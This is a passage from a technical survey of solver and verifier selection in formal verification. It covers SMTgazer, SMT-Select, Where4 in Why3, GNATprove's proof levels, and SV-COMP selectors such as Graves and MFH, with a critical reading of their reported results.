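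Random schedules don't always solve the most formulas. On 5,659 UFNIA formulas, a random schedule solved 3,053, compared with 3,085 for the graph network's single choice and 3,093 for the best single solver. The network's predictions were still useful for ordering the solvers. Because each solver got an equal share of the time, the order affected how soon the schedule solved formulas, but not how many it solved. The schedule's PAR-2 score was 21.6% worse than the best single solver's with the random order and 8.3% better with the predicted order.

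SMTgazer also learns how long to run each solver. It groups the training formulas by their symbol counts and searches for one good schedule per group. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the schedules tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. A new formula gets the schedule of the group it most resembles. Averaged over the six test sets, the first solver in the schedule solved 92.4% of the formulas and the second solved 5.3%.

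As a check, the paper also tests a version without groups, which runs the same schedule on every formula and so doesn't need to read the formula at all:

| Test set | Sibyl | One schedule for all | SMTgazer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QF_BV | 49.66 | 29.51 | 33.12 |
| QF_NIA | 257.33 | 140.78 | 119.50 |
| ELA | 1,539.63 | 5.13 | 4.91 |
| Model checking | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.67 |
| Symbolic execution | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
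| Synthesis | 2.13 | 0.036 | 0.028 |

The single schedule beat Sibyl on four of the six sets and MachSMT on five. On these data, then, having a second solver to fall back on often helped more than reading the formula in detail. Sibyl beat the single schedule on the model checking and symbolic execution queries, where timeouts were rare and most of the difference came from speed.

SMTgazer's headline result, a 44.65% reduction in PAR-2 compared with Sibyl, appears to be the average of the percentage reductions on six sets. Two of these reductions are about 99% because Sibyl did so badly on ELA and synthesis. The average reduction on the other four sets is about 17%.

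SMTgazer also reports results for training on one set of formulas and testing on another, using QF_BV, model checking and symbolic execution sets. It calls the results robust because the number of unsolved formulas changed little, but the PAR-2 scores are much less encouraging. A schedule trained on model checking queries scored 4.06 on symbolic execution, compared with 0.32 for one trained on symbolic execution itself. Always running Yices, the fixed solver for all three sets, would have beaten the transferred schedule in all six combinations of training and test sets.

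### Adding a description of the formula

People who choose a solver by hand often consider where a formula came from. Lu and colleagues designed SMT-Select to use this information too. It is the full version of SMT-Select-Lite, the count-based selector that appeared earlier, and it takes as input the formula's graph and a short English description, which usually comes from the header of the benchmark file. The description may, for example, mention software verification or name the tool that produced the formula.

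SMT-Select uses a three-layer graph network to turn the formula into 64 numbers and an existing language model to turn the description into 768. It compresses the 768 numbers to 64 so that the text doesn't outweigh the graph, and a small network merges the two vectors. Classifiers then compare the solvers in pairs, as in SMT-Select-Lite. Lu and colleagues train the graph network first and freeze it before adding the text.

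The table shows the percentage of the gap between the competition winner and the virtual best solver that each selector closed. A negative value means the selector did worse than always running the winner.

| Logic | MachSMT | Sibyl | Counts only (Lite) | Graph only | Text only | Graph and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABV | 8 | 18 | 71 | 77 | 63 | 79 |
| ALIA | 28 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 68 |
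| BV | 17 | 12 | 38 | 42 | 32 | 54 |
| QF_BV | 7 | −29 | 35 | 48 | 56 | 58 |
| QF_IDL | 6 | −30 | 65 | 70 | 45 | 82 |
| QF_LIA | 85 | 77 | 89 | 93 | 92 | 92 |
| QF_NRA | 17 | −4 | 45 | 51 | 45 | 55 |
| QF_SLIA | 77 | – | 91 | 93 | 87 | 94 |
| UFNIA | −129 | – | 15 | 24 | −4 | 32 |

Removing the text lowers performance by an average of 6.7 percentage points, and removing the graph lowers it by 17. Replacing the graph with symbol counts while keeping the text lowers it by only 5.9 points, so most of what the graph contributes is also available from counts, which take much less computation. The graph may not account for all of the 5.9 points, because the count-based versions use a different type of classifier.

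Perhaps the graph adds so little because the network averages over all nodes at the end, which discards the formula's size. Adding a second copy of the formula with new variables hardly changes the average, although it may double the solver's work. The count-based version keeps this information because its features include file size. Averaging could also be a problem for queries from deductive verifiers. Most of a Verus query can be the standard prelude, so the part that differs between obligations would contribute little to the average.

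Some of the gain from the text may come from identifying the benchmark family. When Lu and colleagues replaced each description with a sentence that only names the family, they still got about half of the improvement on average. With random splits, the model can learn which solver suits a family, but this doesn't help with a family it has never seen.

Descriptions are also less useful when one tool produces all the formulas. The ABV descriptions were nearly identical until Lu and colleagues added summaries of the original programs. Many UFNIA descriptions are nearly identical too, and there selecting solvers from the text alone did worse than the competition winner. A deductive verifier would probably have to generate its own descriptions, for example from the function's name and the kind of proof obligation.

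A small gain can look large when it is expressed as a percentage of the gap. In UFNIA, the winner's average PAR-2 score was about 1,024 seconds and the virtual best solver's was about 1,001. Both scores were high because no solver could solve roughly 40% of the formulas. SMT-Select closed 32% of the gap between them, or about 7 seconds per formula. It solved about six more formulas than the winner in a test set of roughly 1,570.

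### When reading the formula takes too long

Selecting a solver with a graph network means parsing the formula, building the graph and running the network. For SMT-Select, this took less than a second on average in eight of the nine logics and 1.7 seconds in QF_IDL, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the count-based version. Lu and colleagues include this time in their scores, but it makes little difference because timeouts add so much more to them.

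Large formulas are a bigger problem. If building a graph takes more than five seconds, Lu and colleagues stop and use the count-based selector instead. This happened for about 16% of the formulas in QF_BV and QF_IDL, where the average file is over 1.5 megabytes. The network therefore never processes many of the largest formulas, some of which may be where a good choice would save the most time. Training also takes longer, at 5.2 hours for QF_BV compared with less than two minutes for the count-based selector.

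For short queries, a selector that takes a fraction of a second to run can cancel its own benefit. On the symbolic execution queries, Sibyl scored 0.13 seconds per query better than Yices, and a perfect selector would have gained 0.17. *SMTgazer* defines runtime as solver time only, so these figures probably leave out the time to read the query. If building the graph and running the network took 0.2 seconds, Sibyl would be slower overall than always using Yices. It would still save time on the model checking queries, where its gain was 0.5 seconds. *Sibyl Datasets* (2023) includes ready-made graphs, so researchers can skip building them in experiments, but a verifier has to build a new graph for every new obligation.

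A verifier can limit the cost by running its usual solver briefly and building a graph only if that fails, much as SATzilla does with its slow features. Suppose the first attempt lasts t seconds and solves a fraction p of the obligations, and selection takes h seconds. Selecting a solver for every obligation costs h each. Trying the usual solver first costs at most (1 − p)(t + h) on average, since only the unsolved obligations incur the wasted attempt and the selection. This is cheaper whenever

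p > t / (t + h)

The comparison assumes that the selector wouldn't have made the easy obligations much faster. If the first attempt lasts one second and selection takes half a second, p has to exceed two thirds for the attempt to save time. Sundance solved 75.4% of its Verus queries within a second, so a quick first attempt would save time there. It would also reduce the overhead from 83 minutes to at most 25 in the earlier example of 10,000 obligations, nine in ten of which finish within a second. With a count-based selector that takes 0.1 seconds, p would have to exceed 91%, so for queries like those from Verus it would be better to select a solver straight away or make the first attempt much shorter.

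## Ordering solvers inside a verification platform: Where4 and Why3

Where4 (2017), by Healy and colleagues, ranks solvers inside Why3. It gives each obligation to a fixed solver for one second. If that fails, it predicts how well eight solvers would do and tries them in order, starting with the best prediction. Because it ranks all the solvers instead of selecting a single fallback, it can keep trying after a second failure.

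### Why Why3 suits a portfolio

Many deductive verifiers depend on a single solver. Dafny, for instance, translates programs into the intermediate language Boogie and sends the resulting obligations to Z3. Why3 can send the same obligation to about two dozen provers, including SMT solvers and proof assistants. Each prover has a driver, a file that lists the changes Why3 must make to a formula to put it in a form the prover accepts. The solvers in Where4 use four different input formats, so without the drivers, a selector would need its own translations. Tools for other languages, including SPARK for Ada and the Jessie plugin for C, translate their obligations into Why3's logic, so one selector could serve several languages.

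The 1,048 goals from Why3's example programs show how much solvers differ. Healy and colleagues counted which of the eight solvers could prove each goal within 10 seconds:

| Solvers that prove the goal | Goals |
|---|---|
| All eight | 206 |
| At least two, but not all | 551 |
| Only CVC4 | 33 |
| Only Alt-Ergo 1.01 | 25 |
| Only CVC3 | 17 |
| Only one of the other five | 5 |
| None | 211 |

The best single solver, Alt-Ergo 1.01, proves 60.3% of the goals, while a perfect choice of solver for each goal would prove 79.9%. The relative gain is larger for whole programs: perfect choices would verify 48 of the 128, 41% more than the 34 that Alt-Ergo verifies alone. Alt-Ergo's lead over the other solvers may partly reflect the data, since its developers designed it for use with Why3 and the people who wrote the examples probably chose programs that it could handle.

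### From a syntax tree to an order of solvers

Where4 processes a goal in four steps:

1. It runs Alt-Ergo 1.01 for one second and stops if the answer is "valid" or "invalid", Why3's terms for unsat and sat. Developers of portfolios call this step pre-solving.
2. It walks through the goal's syntax tree and computes 28 features, such as the number of function applications, variables and quantifiers, and the depth of the tree.
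3. A random forest predicts a cost for each of the eight solvers.
4. It runs the solvers in order of increasing predicted cost, for up to 10 seconds each, until one returns "valid" or "invalid" or none is left.

The cost combines the runtime with a penalty for inconclusive answers:

- runtime, if the answer is "valid" or "invalid"
- runtime + time limit, if the answer is "unknown"
- runtime + 2 × time limit, if the solver times out or fails with an error

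With a limit of 10 seconds, a timeout therefore counts as about 30, whereas PAR-2 would count it as 20. An "unknown" result counts for less because solvers usually return it quickly, which leaves time for the next solver. An error usually means that the solver doesn't support something in the goal, so it gets the full penalty even if it occurs immediately.

One goal, from a program that computes how many edits separate two strings, shows what the order is worth. It states that any word made of a letter followed by a word u can also be written as some word v followed by a letter, where u and v have the same length. The eight solvers gave these results:

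| Solver | Answer | Runtime (s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC3 | valid | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| Alt-Ergo 0.95 | unknown | 0.13 | 10.1 |
| Alt-Ergo 1.01 | unknown | 0.17 | 10.2 |
| CVC4 | unknown | 0.17 | 10.2 |
| veriT | timeout | 10.11 | 30.1 |
| Z3 4.3.2 | timeout | 10.12 | 30.1 |
| Z3 4.4.1 | timeout | 10.13 | 30.1 |
| Yices | timeout | 10.16 | 30.2 |

Running the solvers in this order proves the goal in 0.36 seconds. The reverse order takes 41.3 seconds, and a random order takes 20.9 seconds on average. Every order ends with the same proof from CVC3.

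Each of the forest's 50 trees assigns the goal to a group of at least five similar training goals and predicts each solver's average cost in that group. The number of function applications influences the predictions most, followed by the average number of arguments.

Where4 counts only what is in the goal and ignores the axioms and definitions that Why3 sends with it. This keeps a long standard prelude from obscuring the part that differs between goals. However, the features also don't capture irrelevant facts that could slow a solver down.

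### How much the predictions help

Healy and colleagues trained the forest on goals from 96 of the programs and tested it on 263 goals from the other 32. No program had goals in both sets, so this is a stricter test than the random splits used for MachSMT.

| Method | Goals proved | Average time per proved goal (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-Ergo 1.01 alone | 177 | 0.33 |
| Where4 | 203 | 1.98 |
| All eight solvers, best order | 203 | 0.37 |
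| All eight solvers, random order | 203 | 5.70 |
| All eight solvers, worst order | 203 | 18.35 |

Where4 proved 203 goals, 26 more than Alt-Ergo, because it can try all eight solvers. Trying all eight proves the same goals in any order, so Where4's predictions only save time. On the goals it proved, they made it almost three times as fast as trying the solvers in a random order.

Running only the solver that Where4 ranks first is a harder test of its predictions. Healy and colleagues found that this proved 175 goals without pre-solving, two fewer than always running Alt-Ergo, and 184 with pre-solving.

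Pre-solving settled 168 of the 263 goals, or 64%. Where4 needs only about 0.056 seconds per goal to compute the features and predict an order, so by the rule at the end of the previous section, a one-second attempt would have to settle about 95% of the goals to save time. Healy and colleagues indeed found no significant time advantage from pre-solving over the whole test set. When Where4 runs only its top choice, though, pre-solving adds an attempt by a second solver, which accounts for the nine additional proofs.

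The forest predicted costs inaccurately, with an R² of 0.28 in cross-validation on the training programs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting each solver's average cost. Its ordering was still useful. Running solvers in that order until one succeeded or all had failed took 15.0 seconds per goal, compared with 12.6 for the best order and 19.1 for a random one, so the forest closed 63% of the gap.

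Linear regression did almost as well, at 15.2 seconds, even though its R² was −0.16, which is worse than predicting the averages. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from putting generally strong solvers first, which requires no information about the goal. Testing a fixed order would have checked this, but Healy and colleagues left it out because they considered any fixed order arbitrary. A natural candidate was the ranking they had already used to choose a solver for pre-solving, which ordered the solvers by how many goals each could prove.

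### Skipping solvers with a high predicted cost

Trying every solver is slow when none can prove the goal. Where4 took an average of 16.35 seconds per goal on the 263 test goals, or about 72 minutes in total. It spent less than seven of those minutes on the 203 goals it proved and the other 65 on the 60 goals that no solver could prove.

To limit this, Where4 can skip every solver whose predicted cost is above a threshold. If it skips all eight, it returns the result from pre-solving. The table shows Healy and colleagues' figures for several thresholds. The last column is the additional time per additional proof, compared with the row above.

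| Threshold | Goals proved | Average time over all goals (s) | Time per additional proof (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 0.37 | – |
| 5 | 177 | 1.77 | 41 |
| 7 | 192 | 4.59 | 49 |
| 10 | 197 | 10.31 | 301 |
| 13 | 203 | 15.24 | 216 |
| None | 203 | 16.35 | no more proofs |

At a threshold of 7, Where4 proves 15 more goals than Alt-Ergo and takes 28% of the time it would need without a threshold. Above 7, each additional proof takes several minutes. Healy and colleagues chose this value using 79 goals from the training programs, so they didn't tune it to the test set. They caution that the right value may not be obvious for new kinds of goals.

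The success rate a solver needs to meet the threshold of 7 depends on how it tends to fail. Suppose a solver takes 0.4 seconds when it succeeds. If it otherwise times out, which has a cost of 30, it must succeed at least 78% of the time for its expected cost to be below 7. If it otherwise returns "unknown" after 0.2 seconds, which has a cost of 10.2, a success rate of 33% is enough. Where4 can therefore try a solver with a low chance of success if it usually fails quickly, but not if it usually runs for the full 10 seconds before failing.

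The data contain no refuted goals, which Healy and colleagues call a serious problem because Where4 would not identify such a goal in practice. A false obligation with quantifiers could easily look like one of the 60 unprovable goals, each of which took Where4 more than a minute without a threshold.

### Schedules that ignore the formula

Another study does include a fixed order, though on competition formulas. Mojžíšek and Hůla (2024), in *Efficient Solver Scheduling and Selection for Satisfiability Modulo Theories (SMT) Problems*, used runs from the 2019 SMT competition, which had a time limit of 2,400 seconds. They compared three methods:

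- **Single choice.** A model reads MachSMT's features and estimates how likely each solver is to finish within various time intervals. The solver with the lowest expected runtime gets all the time.
- **Greedy schedule.** This runs the same three solvers on every formula. Mojžíšek and Hůla pick the solver that solves the most training formulas, remove those formulas, and repeat this twice on what remains. Each solver gets a share of the time based on how long it needs to solve 80% of the training formulas it can solve, and the one with the smallest share goes first.
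- **Dynamic schedule.** This uses the same model as the single choice but can switch solvers. Suppose solver A has an 80% chance of finishing within 1 second and otherwise needs 100, while solver B always needs 30. A has the lower expected runtime, at 20.8 seconds, so it runs first. If it hasn't finished after 1 second, it needs another 99, and the schedule switches to B.

The table shows the share of the PAR-2 gap that each method left open, calculated from their published scores.

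| Logic (formulas) | Single choice | Greedy schedule | Dynamic schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFNIA (6,253) | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| AUFLIA (1,638) | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| QF_NRA (2,842) | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| QF_LIA (3,136) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

The greedy schedule beat the single choice in three of the four logics without using any information from the formulas, partly because it can try three solvers. The dynamic schedule can also try several, but it did slightly or clearly worse than the greedy schedule in the same three logics. Mojžíšek and Hůla point out that the dynamic schedule's scores are also theoretical, because a real tool would have to pause solvers and resume them later.

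The greedy schedule works well when most solvers finish quickly or not at all. In one UFNIA test, it gave Z3 1.8 seconds, CVC4 125.5 and the prover Vampire the remaining 2,273, so little time was lost when the first two failed. In QF_LIA, the three solvers needed similar times, and the schedule split the time limit almost evenly. In one test, the first solver got 714 seconds, although it solved three quarters of its formulas within 13 seconds. The schedule solved 20 more formulas than choosing a single solver did, but its PAR-2 score was worse because many formulas had to wait for a later solver.

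Short time slices appear to suit verification goals too. In the Why3 data, Z3 4.4.1 returned 518 valid or unknown answers within a quarter of a second, and only a little over a hundred more in the following minute. Running the solvers in a fixed order, with about a second each, might therefore achieve much of Where4's performance, but nobody seems to have tested this on the Why3 goals.

Running solvers one after another is only one way to combine them. *Data-Driven Design and Evaluation of SMT Meta-Solving Strategies* (2021) describes four patterns for building a combined solver and estimates their performance from runs of seven solvers on about 17,000 formulas:

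| Pattern | How it works | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest verdict | Run several solvers and accept the first answer | Uses many processors, and one faulty solver can decide the result |
| Majority vote | Run several solvers and accept the most common answer | Has to wait for enough solvers to finish |
| Feature-based selection | Choose a solver from features of the formula | A wrong choice can use up the time limit |
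| Verdict-based second attempt | Run one solver and let its answer decide whether to run another | Adds the time of the second run |

Where4 combines the last two patterns. It treats any conclusive answer as correct, whereas the 2021 study also considers accuracy, which matters because solvers have bugs. In verification, a wrong "unsat" is the more dangerous error because it marks faulty code as verified. To guard against this, a tool could use the second-attempt pattern to confirm "unsat" answers with another solver, but it would then have to run two solvers on every valid obligation. The Why3 data contain no "invalid" answers, so no two solvers could contradict each other, and the data can't show how often this check would help.

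### What Why3 and SPARK run by default

Why3 leaves the choice of prover to the user. According to the Why3 manual, the command-line tool sends goals to the one prover the user names. The graphical interface lists all installed provers and ready-made strategies, which are scripts of prover calls and transformations. Users also set the time limit and how many provers may run in parallel.

Where4 can appear in Why3's list as if it were an ordinary solver, but Why3 then applies its time limit, 5 seconds by default in 2016, to the whole sequence of solvers. If the first solver uses up the limit, the others never run. Healy and colleagues therefore recommend the stand-alone version for a first pass over many files.

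SPARK, a subset of Ada for high-reliability software, has a more definite schedule. Its verifier, GNATprove, uses Why3 internally. With no options set, it runs only the solver cvc5 and has no time limit, as AdaCore's *Command Line Invocation* explains. Instead, it stops after 100 reasoning steps, which makes the results repeatable on different machines. Users who want more power can choose one of five levels, which AdaCore's *How to Run GNATprove* defines as follows:

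| Level | Provers, in order | Time limit per prover (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cvc5 | 1 |
| 1 | cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | 1 |
| 2 | cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | 5 |
| 3 | cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | 20 |
| 4 | cvc5, Z3, Alt-Ergo | 60 |

GNATprove tries the provers in this order until one succeeds or all have failed. The order is the same for every obligation, and the documented levels involve no prediction. For 1,000 formulas that no prover can settle, level 1 uses at most 50 minutes of processor time and level 4 at most 50 hours.

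AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* gives users advice that resembles the second-attempt pattern. It recommends raising the proof level until no more checks are proved, but notes that more time helps only if a prover reached a limit. If the provers stopped before reaching a limit, a different prover or proof strategy is more likely to work. Where4's cost function also distinguishes timeouts from unknown answers, but Where4 uses the distinction only to rank solvers before they run.

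A verifier can also change the formula rather than the solver. By default, GNATprove generates one formula for each check, such as an assertion or a possible overflow. In its "progressive" mode, it tries this formula first and, if that fails, considers the paths through the program separately. This produces simpler formulas, but more of them. For example, splitting Where4's 1,048 goals with one of Why3's transformations would produce 7,489.

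GNATprove stores the time and number of steps that each proof took. For an obligation already proved, its replay mode reruns the prover that succeeded last time, with slightly higher limits. Why3 stores the prover, its version, the limits and the result of each attempt, and can rerun the stored proofs. Where4 needs this kind of data for training, so a project that uses either tool already collects examples from its own code.

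## Choosing a whole verifier from the program's source

The selectors described so far choose a solver for a formula, so they can run only after a verifier has translated the program. Dozens of verifiers accept the same C source file and analyse it in different ways, so a selector can also choose the verifier from the source code alone, before any proof obligation exists. There is usually no such choice for Dafny and Verus programs, since each language has its own verifier.

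Most of the data come from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, count 61 verifiers and 36,402 tasks for C in the latest edition. A task consists of a program and a property, for example that the program always terminates. Under the rules in SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, a verifier has 15 minutes of processor time to answer "true" (the property holds), "false" (it doesn't) or "unknown". Most verifiers combine several techniques, including these:

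- Bounded model checking, as in ESBMC, looks for errors within a limited number of loop iterations.
- k-induction tries to prove that if k steps in a row are free of errors, the next one is too.
- Abstraction refinement starts from a coarse model of the program and adds detail whenever the model contains an error that the real program can't produce.
- Abstract interpretation computes a rough description of the values each variable can take, such as a range, which can cover all iterations of a loop at once.

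The choice of technique can determine whether a verifier finishes. *MFH* (Su, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an unsigned integer x starts at 0, and a loop adds 2 until x is at least 268,435,455. The program then asserts that x is even. The bounded model checker CBMC ran out of memory while unrolling the loop's 134 million iterations, and several verifiers that use k-induction timed out. Verifiers that use abstract interpretation finished within 20 seconds, and one of them, AISE, took 0.16 seconds.

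K-induction suits a very similar program. Leeson and Dwyer (2022), in *Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks*, discuss a loop that starts x at a large even number and subtracts 2 while x > 0. K-induction was the fastest of the four techniques they tried, probably because the assertion follows from the exit condition, since an unsigned x can only leave this loop at 0, which is even. In the first program, the exit condition implies only that x is large, so the proof also has to establish that x stayed even.

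No verifier is best at everything. In 2026, SV-COMP ranked UAutomizer first overall, Symbiotic first for finding errors and PROTON first for termination. About a third of the 2025 entries used a portfolio or some form of algorithm selection, according to *CHCVerif* (2025).

### Variable roles and loop patterns

*Empirical software metrics for benchmarking of verification tools* (Demyanova, Pani and colleagues, 2017) describes a program by how it uses variables, what kinds of loops it has and how complicated its control flow is.

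They define 27 roles for variables, such as counter, array index, bit vector and file descriptor. Each metric is the share of the program's variables that have a given role. A quick analysis finds the roles by elimination. For example, one function counts the 1s in the binary form of x. Its loop copies x to `x_old`, replaces x with `x & (x-1)` and adds 1 to n. To find the variables with the role "linear", the analysis starts with all three. It removes x, because `&` is not a linear operation, and then `x_old`, because its value comes from x. Only n remains, so the metric for this role is 1/3.

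The loop metrics measure the share of loops in each of four classes. In the simplest class, a variable moves by constant steps towards a fixed limit, so the loop must end. A loop is "bounded" if it and every loop enclosing it meet this condition. A third class relaxes these conditions, and all remaining loops are "hard". Five more metrics describe control flow, including the number of basic blocks (stretches of code without branches) and the number of recursive calls.

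Many of these metrics correspond to weaknesses that the verifiers' developers had reported. For example, unbounded loops were an obstacle for CBMC, and CPAchecker did not support recursion at the time.

For each verifier, Demyanova and colleagues train a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to predict whether its answer will be correct, unknown or wrong. Their portfolio then runs the verifier with the highest estimated probability of being correct. If the classifiers predict that no verifier will be correct, the portfolio runs one that will probably return "unknown" rather than one that will probably be wrong.

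On SV-COMP data, the portfolio scored 16% more points than the overall winner in 2014, 13% more in 2015 and 66% more in 2016, but it never took part in the competition. Demyanova and colleagues trained it on a random 60% of each year's tasks and looked up the recorded results of the verifiers it chose for the other 40%. As with MachSMT, the random split made the test fairly lenient, because many faulty programs in SV-COMP are slightly changed copies of correct ones. SV-COMP has since limited training to 20% of the tasks, and its rules forbid verifiers from using comments or variable names to recognise a task.

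Computing the metrics and choosing a verifier took about one second, whereas the 2016 winner, UltimateAutomizer, needed a median of 24.9 seconds per task.

### From metrics to program graphs

Simple counts of a program's statements ignore their order. Leeson and Dwyer illustrate this with two programs along these lines:

```
A: x=0; y=1; while (x==0) { x=x+2; } y=y+1; assert(x==y);
B: x=0; y=1; while (x==0) { y=y+1; } x=x+2; assert(x==y);
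```

Program A runs its loop once and reaches the assertion with x = y = 2. Program B never leaves its loop, so its assertion can't fail, but a bounded model checker can't prove this by following a limited number of iterations. Counting statements or operators gives the same result for both programs. Variable roles would distinguish them, because x is a loop variable that changes inside the loop only in A. But Demyanova and colleagues found other pairs of programs that differ in a single comparison operator and that their metrics can't distinguish.

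PeSCo, which has competed in SV-COMP since 2019, chooses one of six configurations of CPAchecker by comparing the new program with its training programs. It represents each program as a graph, made of the syntax tree plus edges for control flow, function calls and data dependence. A graph kernel, a function that measures how similar two graphs are, then compares the substructures of these graphs.

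Leeson and Dwyer's selector, Graves, applies a graph neural network to a similar graph. It also takes the property as input, since a verifier that is good at proving termination may be poor at finding memory errors. They used 10 verifiers and 8,330 tasks from SV-COMP 2018, training on 80% of the tasks and testing on 10%. They had already excluded another 13% because the graphs were too large for training.

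| Selector | Chose a successful verifier | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graves | 85.6% | 0.734 |
| PeSCo's graph kernel | – | 0.654 |
| Best fixed choice | 69.7% | 0.243 |
| Random | 41.4% | 0.002 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the selector put all ten verifiers in the right order. The first column leaves out tasks that all or none of the verifiers could solve. Leeson and Dwyer could not reproduce the graph kernel's results, so its figure comes from its developers.

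Graves solved 76% of the tasks in the full test set, counting the time it spent on selection, which averaged one second. It solved 9.3% more tasks than CPA-Seq, the best single verifier. A perfect selector would have solved 87% of the tasks, so Graves closed a little over a third of the gap between CPA-Seq and perfect selection. With a limit of 56 seconds per task, Graves solved as many tasks as CPA-Seq did with a limit of 900 seconds.

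The graph's connections contributed surprisingly little. Leeson and Dwyer also trained a version without message passing, which relies roughly on the kinds of syntax nodes in a program and their proportions. It chose a successful verifier 85.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the full network, although its rank correlation fell to 0.706. This version can't distinguish programs A and B, but such pairs are apparently too rare in SV-COMP to affect the results much. Hand-written rules can also work well. VeriAbs, which picks its techniques by simple checks on a program's loops and inputs, had won SV-COMP's reachability category four years in a row when Leeson and Dwyer wrote.

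### Predicting techniques before verifiers

MFH, the selector by Su and colleagues, first predicts which techniques suit a program and then which verifier to run. It has no direct data on which techniques work, so it infers them from a table of the techniques that each verifier implements. If the verifiers that solve a task mostly use abstract interpretation, that technique gets a high weight for the task. A graph neural network learns to predict these weights, and a small second network turns them into a ranking of verifiers. Adding a verifier requires retraining only the second network.

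The test used 1,413 tasks from SV-COMP 2024 and ten verifiers:

| Selector | Chose a successful verifier | Chose the best verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MFH | 91.47% | 81.64% |
| Graves (retrained) | 88.96% | 77.51% |
| Best verifier for each property | 48.41% | 23.00% |
| Random | 48.05% | 10.26% |

The third selector, which runs the verifier with the best record on the property being checked, oddly succeeded only slightly more often than random choice. In Leeson and Dwyer's test, even a single fixed verifier did far better than random. The comparison with Graves is therefore more informative than the comparison with this baseline.

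MFH can also retry after a failure by lowering the weights of the techniques that the failed verifier uses. One retry raised the success rate to 97.23% and a second raised it to 98.67%. Both are much larger gains over the rate without retries than MFH's 2.5-point lead over Graves. With ten more verifiers to choose from, the rate without retries fell only slightly, to 90.63%.

MFH did much worse on two SV-COMP tracks absent from its training data, concurrent programs and large software systems. It chose a successful verifier for 31.15% of these 1,021 tasks. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar function calls, such as those that create threads.

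### When a fast answer is wrong

Research on selecting SMT solvers mostly assumes that the solvers' answers are correct, but this assumption is unsafe for whole verifiers. In 2015, some bounded model checkers gave wrong answers on up to 10% of SV-COMP tasks. A selector that rewards speed may favour a verifier that stops unrolling a loop too early and wrongly reports "true", because stopping early makes it fast.

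Demyanova and colleagues measured this effect on the 2014 data. They compared two ways of choosing among the verifiers that their models expected to be correct:

| Choice | Correct | Wrong | Unknown | Score | Runtime (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted runtime | 92% | 2% | 6% | 1,244 | 920 |
| Highest probability of being correct | 94% | 1% | 5% | 1,443 | 2,866 |

Choosing by speed cut the runtime by two thirds but roughly doubled the share of wrong answers.

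How bad this is depends on the penalty. SV-COMP's current scoring, which Beyer, in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, dates to 2021, gives 2 points for a correct "true" and 1 for a correct "false". A timeout counts as "unknown" and scores 0. A false alarm costs 16 points, and a wrong "true" costs 32. If a "true" answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32

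The expected score for answering "true" is positive only if the probability p of being right is above 94.1%, and the threshold for "false" is the same. A selector that maximises its SV-COMP score should therefore choose a verifier that is certain to time out over one whose answer has a 90% chance of being right. Earlier penalties were milder. UltimateAutomizer came first in 2016, but under the 2014 or 2015 rules CBMC would have won, despite wrong answers on 6% of the tasks, and UltimateAutomizer would not have made the top three.

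Graves is trained on SV-COMP scores minus a penalty for time, so wrong answers rank low in its training data. MFH penalizes wrong answers much less. Its training score starts at 2 for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown", −1 for a false alarm and −2 for a wrong "true", minus the fractions of the time and memory limits that the verifier used. A timeout that used half the memory scores 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5, which is worse than an instant false alarm at about −1. An instant "true" also has a higher expected score than this timeout if it is right more than one time in eight. This scoring may be acceptable for comparing verifiers on a benchmark, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to trust code. Su and colleagues report only how often the chosen verifier succeeded, so MFH's failures could be timeouts, wrong answers or both.

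Another safeguard is to check the verifier's answer afterwards. SV-COMP generally awards points only if a separate program confirms the verifier's witness, a file with evidence such as loop invariants or a path to the error. Some categories, including proofs of memory safety, have no such check.

### Choosing a solver from a circuit description

Hardware verification offers a similar early choice. Engineers describe circuits in register-transfer-level (RTL) code and add assertions about how the circuit should behave. In Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, a language model writes the assertions, and a simple rule picks the SMT solver before the tool builds the full proof instance. The rule uses a structural score:

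χ = D_A × W + D_M + D_R / I_C

D_A is the density of arithmetic operations, W is the main width of the data paths in bits, and D_M is the density of multiplexers, which switch between signals. D_R is the total memory size in bits, and I_C measures how complex the memory indexing is. The three terms represent wide arithmetic, control logic and memory. The tool rescales and weights them so that memory doesn't dominate.

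The tests covered nine benchmarks and four solvers: Yices, Bitwuzla, Z3 and cvc5. Each proof covers a fixed number of clock cycles, and the score is the average time per cycle. The rule picked the fastest solver every time and averaged 0.491 seconds per cycle, 49% less than the 0.970 seconds for always running Yices.

The rule departs from Yices on only two designs, a memory queue and a circuit for the SHA-3 hash function, and the queue accounts for about 94% of this gain. The average gives every design equal weight, although the proofs range from 15 to 500 cycles. Multiplying by the number of cycles gives a total of about 246 seconds for Yices and 165 for the rule, a saving of a third. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, and they call one of the nine benchmarks a "calibration point", so the rule's perfect record may partly reflect tuning.

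The choice of solver helps repeatedly. To find weak assertions, the tool inserts 20 faults into the circuit per round and uses the same solver each time to check whether the assertions catch them. But the score depends only on the circuit, so if the language model writes one easy assertion and one very hard one for the same design, both get the same score and solver.

### Early and late selection

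Choosing a verifier from the source avoids having to translate the program into a formula first, a step that can fail. In the example with 134 million iterations, CBMC ran out of memory before it had a formula to solve, so a formula-level selector could not have helped. Early selection can also switch to a technique that produces entirely different formulas, and it adds little time for large programs. If a verifier generates 1,000 queries, a selector that takes half a second per query adds over eight minutes, whereas Graves typically adds one second in total.

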